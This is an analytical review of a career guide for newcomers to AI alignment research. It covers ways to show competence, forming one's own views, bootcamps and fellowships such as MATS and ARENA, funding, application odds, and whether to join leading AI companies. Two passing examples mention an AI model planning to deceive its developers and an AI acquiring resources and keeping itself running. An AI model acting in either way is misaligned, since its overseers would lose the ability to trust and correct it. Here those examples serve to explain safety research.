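Rogers-Smith tells people to concentrate on becoming competent first, and then to look for signals of competence that are hard to fake. In the guide's ranking, a replication is a stronger signal if the code is public, and stronger still if the person also writes a blog post about what they learned. Even failed research counts for more if the person writes about the failure. For PhD applications, the guide ranks four signals from weakest to strongest: having done some research, a paper posted online, a published paper, and a published paper with a reference from someone who has seen many students and predicted well which would succeed.

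Each step up gives a stranger more to check. AI has weakened the engineering ranking more than the academic one, because a model can write the code and the blog post. It can't replace a recommendation from someone who has watched a student work for a year and is willing to risk their own reputation. A written account is still useful if the applicant can answer questions about it, such as why they abandoned an approach or how they knew a result was wrong.

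Employers still ask for public work. In 2025, Benjamin Todd and a colleague at 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring, and 38 responded. *Survey results* reports that they strongly urged applicants to publish projects, blog posts, comments and videos, and to build things with AI and show them off. They gave this advice because employers need to know that applicants can do the work and are "proactive, energetic, and reasonable". These qualities go beyond technical skill, and public work can show initiative even when AI wrote part of it.

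The survey is weak support for any particular reader's plan. The leaders were hiring for policy and operations as well as research, and the newsletter reporting their answers doesn't give the number who recommended publishing or the number who never replied. Several respondents thought a course or fellowship could give talented people enough background in AI safety to be hired, but not for technical research. A bigger problem is that a survey of employers only records what they say they like. Testing whether publishing helps would require comparing similar applicants who did and didn't publish, including those who weren't hired. People who write good blog posts may already be better at the job, in which case a mediocre post written to follow this advice would do little.

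### Forming your own views

Finally, Rogers-Smith wants newcomers to learn to reach their own conclusions about AI risk and about which research reduces it. Forming your own views means building a detailed argument from basic beliefs about the world to a claim such as "this line of research could help", without deferring to other people. If someone questions any step, you should be able to give further reasons for it.

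The case for forming your own views is that nobody knows which technique would make advanced AI safe. Newcomers therefore can't just help to build it, and those who choose projects need some basis for choosing. Shah, whom Rogers-Smith quotes at length, sees people enter an area, spend minutes or perhaps hours on why others work on it, and then carry on for years without looking for flaws in the argument. Shah expects this to make much of their work orders of magnitude less useful than it could be. Rogers-Smith adds that few people have thought through the whole problem in detail, that junior people thinking about the big picture had produced much of the best recent work, and that believing in your work is motivating.

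A beginner's view can be useful without being more accurate than an expert's. If experienced researchers disagree as much as Rogers-Smith reports, many of them must be badly wrong, and a beginner with 50 hours of reading is unlikely to do better. But a beginner who can explain how their project would reduce risk can also notice when it no longer would, which they couldn't do if they had taken the project on trust. They can still give experts' opinions a lot of weight when making a large decision, such as whether to leave a job.

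The more control people have over their work, the more they need their own views on alignment. In 2022 DeepMind was happy to talk to would-be contributors with very basic knowledge of alignment, such as being able to explain why an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. Those contributors could be useful without detailed views of their own, but they had to trust DeepMind to choose valuable research, and they couldn't lead it. Rogers-Smith thinks people can put off forming their views while they learn to code, but should think fairly carefully about alignment before they choose a PhD topic.

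Two things have probably made having your own views more valuable since then: job interviews, and AI being weaker at judgement than at code. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, drawing on a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a "culture interview" with questions about values and ethical dilemmas, in which Anthropic expects applicants to think critically about the company itself. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so people's advantage may be temporary.

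Rogers-Smith suggests asking a researcher how their work would reduce the risk, then paraphrasing the answer until the researcher agrees with the paraphrase. For example, a student might tell an interpretability researcher, "So your tool would show us if a model was planning to deceive its developers." The researcher might reply that it would only show where to look, and that someone would still have to work out what the model was doing. The student has now found a step in the argument that they had missed, and can ask who is working on it.

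Another method is to open a blank document, set a timer for an hour and write from first principles about a single question. Rogers-Smith suggests questions such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, when the first AGI will arrive, and which alignment strategies would work. People won't answer any of these in an hour, but they will quickly find out which of their opinions they can't defend. Holden Karnofsky's "minimal-trust investigations", in which a person checks a claim while taking as little as possible on trust, are slower and suit a narrower question.

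Rogers-Smith acknowledges that beginners can find all this paralysing. A student who thinks they must first settle whether AI will kill everyone will not write much code. He mostly responds by reassuring people that they don't need their own views straight away, and that some never will. Buck Shlegeris, then at Redwood, suggested that undergraduates read whatever interests them for a couple of hours a week and aim to think carefully about most of the big questions over their years at university. That is better advice for a beginner than "read everything", which Rogers-Smith passes on with a warning that it won't be possible or good for most people.

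Rogers-Smith's advice on burnout comes from experience. The warning sign is that work has become a slog and you dread it when you wake up. Online tests for depression, anxiety and burnout take less than half an hour in total, and grants can pay for a therapist. Rogers-Smith thinks alignment may be especially hard on some people, because its premise is frightening, jobs are few, and many people don't thrive on unstructured work such as replicating papers and forming their own views. Someone following this plan alone in the evenings would do a lot of this unstructured work. For those who are struggling, Rogers-Smith suggests talking to friends or to people who have been through something similar, taking time off, or trying a different kind of work.

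## Training programmes, funding and the choice of a first employer

Rogers-Smith's guide recommends four programmes that gave newcomers teachers, classmates and deadlines. Two of the four still run, both under new names.

The AGI Safety Fundamentals seminar was the least demanding programme. Small groups met online to discuss readings on alignment, and the workload was light enough to complete alongside a job or a degree. By the 2023 round, announced in BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, a four-week project followed the eight weeks of discussion. Its successor, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, is shorter and still consists of reading, writing and discussion, so it doesn't teach participants to build models.

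Redwood's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) did teach that. Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, asked for strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, and warned them to expect eight hours of pair programming a day. In the first round, participants wrote an image classifier from scratch, rebuilt part of PyTorch, and then built two well-known language models. The main curriculum contained little about alignment. Rogers-Smith recommends replicating whole papers, but Buck thought people learn faster from small exercises, so the bootcamp used those. Redwood hired three of the 28 participants, a high share given that about two-thirds were students who couldn't start a job yet. Redwood ran MLAB twice in 2022 and says on its website that it has no plans to run it again.

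ARENA, a bootcamp in London, now serves much the same purpose. Its ninth round, in October and November 2026, had about 30 places. Participants start with structured exercises on transformers, reinforcement learning and ways of testing models, and most spend the final week replicating a paper. ARENA therefore uses both Buck's method and Rogers-Smith's. TARA teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays in cities around Asia and the Pacific. It tracked 15 graduates from 2025, and nine of them found a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year.

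The ML Safety Scholars programme was for undergraduates who had not yet learned ML. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) describes nine paid weeks of ML, deep learning and safety, taught largely through public university courses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (2022), 63 students graduated. The shorter version in the Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* was for students who already knew deep learning, so it excluded the beginners the original was meant for. ARENA has an optional first week on neural networks, which is not much time for a beginner.

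Rogers-Smith recommended the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme to would-be theorists as a way to absorb an experienced researcher's worldview. In 2022 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted applicants who had done technical research and knew alignment about as well as someone who had finished the seminar. Participants read for four weeks before starting work with a mentor. The programme is now called MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and theory is one of its seven tracks. Its largest cohort, in summer 2026, had 120 fellows, and it now runs three cohorts a year.

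| Programme | Format | Whom it suits | Cost or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's Technical AI Safety | 30 hours online, over six days or six weeks | Technical people who know roughly how language models are trained | Free |
| ARENA | Four or five weeks in London | People who code well in Python and know some of the mathematics | No stipend, but travel, housing and food are free |
| MATS | Next open cohort: 1 June to 20 August 2027 | People ready to do research under a mentor, with or without ML experience | $19,200, plus housing and food |
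| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027, mainly in Berkeley | Strong Python programmers who know the basics of ML and AI safety | $8,400 a month |

Applications for the MATS summer cohort open on 17 December 2026. Astra, described in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, is longer than MATS and also pairs each fellow with a senior researcher. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026.

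### Asking for supervision and money

People who want research experience outside these programmes often have to email a professor who doesn't know them. Rogers-Smith tells them to read some of the professor's papers and the main papers in the field first, and to mention these in the email along with relevant courses, replications and good grades. A student might write that they had rebuilt the method in the professor's latest paper, got a different result on the smallest model and would like to find out why, which very few strangers who write to professors could say. 80,000 Hours adds that PhD students and postdoctoral researchers can be more responsive than professors, and that students who already have funding should say so.

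Rogers-Smith recommends a supervisor who supervises well and has time, which usually rules out the most famous person in the department. He also suggests picking a topic that interests the supervisor, even if it has nothing to do with alignment, because the student will get more feedback. That is good advice for a summer project, where the student loses little if the topic proves unimportant.

Rogers-Smith thinks people don't apply for funding enough. They assume they must already be doing valuable research, but students are prime candidates because a little money makes a big difference to them. The guide's default is the Long-Term Future Fund, which in 2022 took applications at any time. Rogers-Smith suggests asking it to fund, among other things, time to study, a tutor, a paper replication, unpaid work as a research assistant and the fees for PhD applications. Rogers-Smith advises applicants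 to explain plainly how the project would help alignment, or how it would advance their career compared with what they would do otherwise. Naming a referee whom the fund respects also helps.

According to the guide, applying to the fund takes one to two hours. If a student has even a 5% chance of getting $4,000 for tutoring, the application is worth $200 on average, or at least $100 an hour, which is more than most students can earn.

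This calculation leaves out the people who have to read the applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of publications on hiring by organisations and researchers, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. They give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and miss good opportunities because they have too little time. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of staff in 2023 and its managers changed often, so applicants may not get the quick reply that Rogers-Smith promised.

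Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy when Rogers-Smith was writing, probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, but it doesn't fund some categories of project. In 2022 it had separate schemes for undergraduates, people early in their careers and PhD students. That list is now too old to rely on, so applicants should check what funders currently offer before they start writing. BlueDot also makes small grants to people who have taken its courses. For many people, a fellowship is now a better way to pay for time to learn, because it provides a mentor as well as a salary. One MATS alumnus found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

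### Whether to apply anyway

BlueDot tells people who don't quite match its description of a participant to "apply anyway". Rogers-Smith likewise suggests that even people with no track record and no well-placed referee consider applying for grants immediately.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its writer's own unpublished research. It also forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the technical staff counted in the whole field a year earlier. Acceptance rates can be this low with so many places because people apply to several programmes. If every programme accepted 3%, filling 2,000 places would take about 67,000 applications. If each person sent five and nobody took two places, about 13,000 people would be competing, and 15% of them would get in somewhere.

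If a person sends ten applications, each with an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74%. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one offer. Real applications are not independent, because they share a CV, a set of references and often the same essay. A weakness that puts off one reader will probably put off the next.

The 3% is also an average over very different people. It would still be 3% if a tenth of applicants had a 21% chance at each programme and the rest had a 1% chance. After ten applications, the stronger applicants would each have about a 91% chance of at least one offer, and the rest about 10%. Overall, 18% of applicants would get an offer, compared with 26% if everyone had a 3% chance at each programme. Applicants who knew which group they were in could ignore the average, but most don't know.

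Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 126 (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. The first screen removed fewer than 10% of applicants, so passing it was only a weak sign of an offer. Reaching the stage where mentors choose, as 36.5% did, was a much stronger one.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) found that mentors put 15.2% of returning applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. About two-thirds of the people on those lists got offers. Some returning applicants had probably improved, while others may have reapplied because they came close the first time. MATS encourages people to reapply and doesn't count an earlier rejection against them.

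Approaching more than two mentors also seems to help. At MATS, applicants who get far enough choose among "streams", each run by one or more mentors. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 5.5% of those who chose one or two streams and 18.7% of those who chose three to five, although the two groups' applications had nearly the same average score. The analysis concludes that applying widely matters little once an applicant's quality is taken into account. That conclusion doesn't fit its own statistical model, which gives the number of streams more weight than the score. The people who chose only one or two streams may have differed in ways the score missed, but adding a third or fourth takes little extra effort.

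The best argument for applying despite doubt is that selectors are not very good at predicting who will do well. MATS (2026) reports that, across three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. An online coding test helped predict who was admitted, but not how mentors rated them. These comparisons make any selection method look worse than it is, because mentors rate only admitted applicants, and the clearly unsuitable have already been rejected. Even so, a rejection is weak evidence that someone can't do the work.

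Applying still takes time. ARENA expects its form to take no more than 90 minutes. The first stage of a MATS application takes a few hours and includes two essays and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who advance on the empirical track then spend another three to five hours on a coding assessment. Ten applications at three hours each would take as long as BlueDot's whole technical course. Someone who keeps failing at the first stage would do better to take the course or finish a project before reapplying with something new to show.

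### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded organisations in the field that are still active. Its newer figure, for those who finished before 2026, is 75%. The drop may only mean that the latest graduates are still looking for work. Other programmes advertise similar numbers, with over 80% for Astra's first cohort and 90% for LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London.

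These figures don't show what the programmes achieved. MATS selects capable people who already want to work on alignment, and many of them would have found a way in without it. Even a programme that taught nothing could report 80% if it selected well enough. A fairer test would compare the careers of people MATS narrowly accepted with those of people it narrowly rejected. MATS could start with the 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026.

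For now, the closest thing to such a comparison is what alumni believe would have happened otherwise. MATS (2024) surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, but well over a third of them were doing it independently, not in a job or internship. The true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to about 90%, if all of them were.

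Most respondents thought MATS had helped them, and 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who only thought it possible. Only 8% of those who had passed a first round of job interviews said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. One respondent said that Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models, would not exist without MATS. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

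Part of the benefit may be a loss to other job applicants. When a later survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference, according to MATS (2026). Skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV mostly helps its owner get a job that someone else would otherwise have got, unless it also helps employers choose better. This distinction matters a lot to a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, though not much to a reader deciding whether to apply.

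### Choosing a first employer

Rogers-Smith suggests spending the first couple of years wherever you will grow fastest, and then working wherever you can do the best alignment work, because most of a person's impact comes later in their career and the vast majority of good mentors work outside alignment. The plan depends on making the move, and Rogers-Smith worries that people will spend two years building skills and then stay put, since it is easy to persuade yourself that your current work is helping. This can happen even at companies that claim to care about safety.

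Straight after that warning, Rogers-Smith calls a job at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood or OpenAI a "safe bet". This surprised a commenter, who said Redwood seemed fine but the other three were the leading companies in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. The commenter asked whether Rogers-Smith meant the companies as a whole or only their safety teams, and said that sending newcomers to work anywhere in them "seems very bad".

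The objection is strong, and other parts of the guide support it. Rogers-Smith writes that becoming excellent might not be good if it means advancing capabilities, and that scaling up large language models is "probably pretty bad". All three companies scale up these models. In their defence, Rogers-Smith mentions Anthropic's view that good alignment research requires working with the most advanced models, and admits to not knowing how coherent the distinction between safety and capabilities is. The distinction is blurred in places. For example, training a model on human preferences makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. But some jobs are clearly safety work or clearly capabilities work, and a newcomer can usually tell which from the job description.

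"Safe bet" is fair if it means that an engineer will learn a lot. 80,000 Hours kept that part of the advice, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three places to learn empirical research. But instead of calling such jobs safe, it warned that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm.

Events at OpenAI have also made the phrase look worse. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic to do similar work. At Google, the 2023 merger of Google Brain into DeepMind blurred a distinction in the guide, which had listed DeepMind as a safe bet and Brain as a place to build skills outside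 a safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have technical safety teams, and researchers from all three mentor MATS fellows.

The main argument for joining one of these teams is that staff can study models before release and have some chance of getting any problems they find fixed. The main argument against is that a safety team improves its company's reputation and makes its products easier to sell, while executives can close the team or ignore it. Both arguments are about safety teams, so neither gives someone who cares mostly about alignment much reason to take a capabilities job at the same company, except as training. In that case, Rogers-Smith's worry about never leaving applies in full.

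MATS (2024) provides a little evidence on how often people end up in such jobs. Three alumni of the early programmes described themselves as working on capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, though one combined this with alignment. Three is a small number, but people who had drifted away from alignment may have been less inclined to answer the survey. A newcomer who takes a capabilities job for the training could set a date for leaving and tell a friend in the field, who can ask about it when the date comes.

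Many newcomers won't have this choice. Most of a group that stayed on at MATS for extra research in spring 2024 hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. By that December, 17% of the group had no job. If people can't get into any of the four employers, Rogers-Smith advises those who hope to direct their own research to put more weight on having colleagues who think about alignment. Those who expect to contribute mainly as engineers should instead look for the best engineers they can learn from, even if none of them works on safety.
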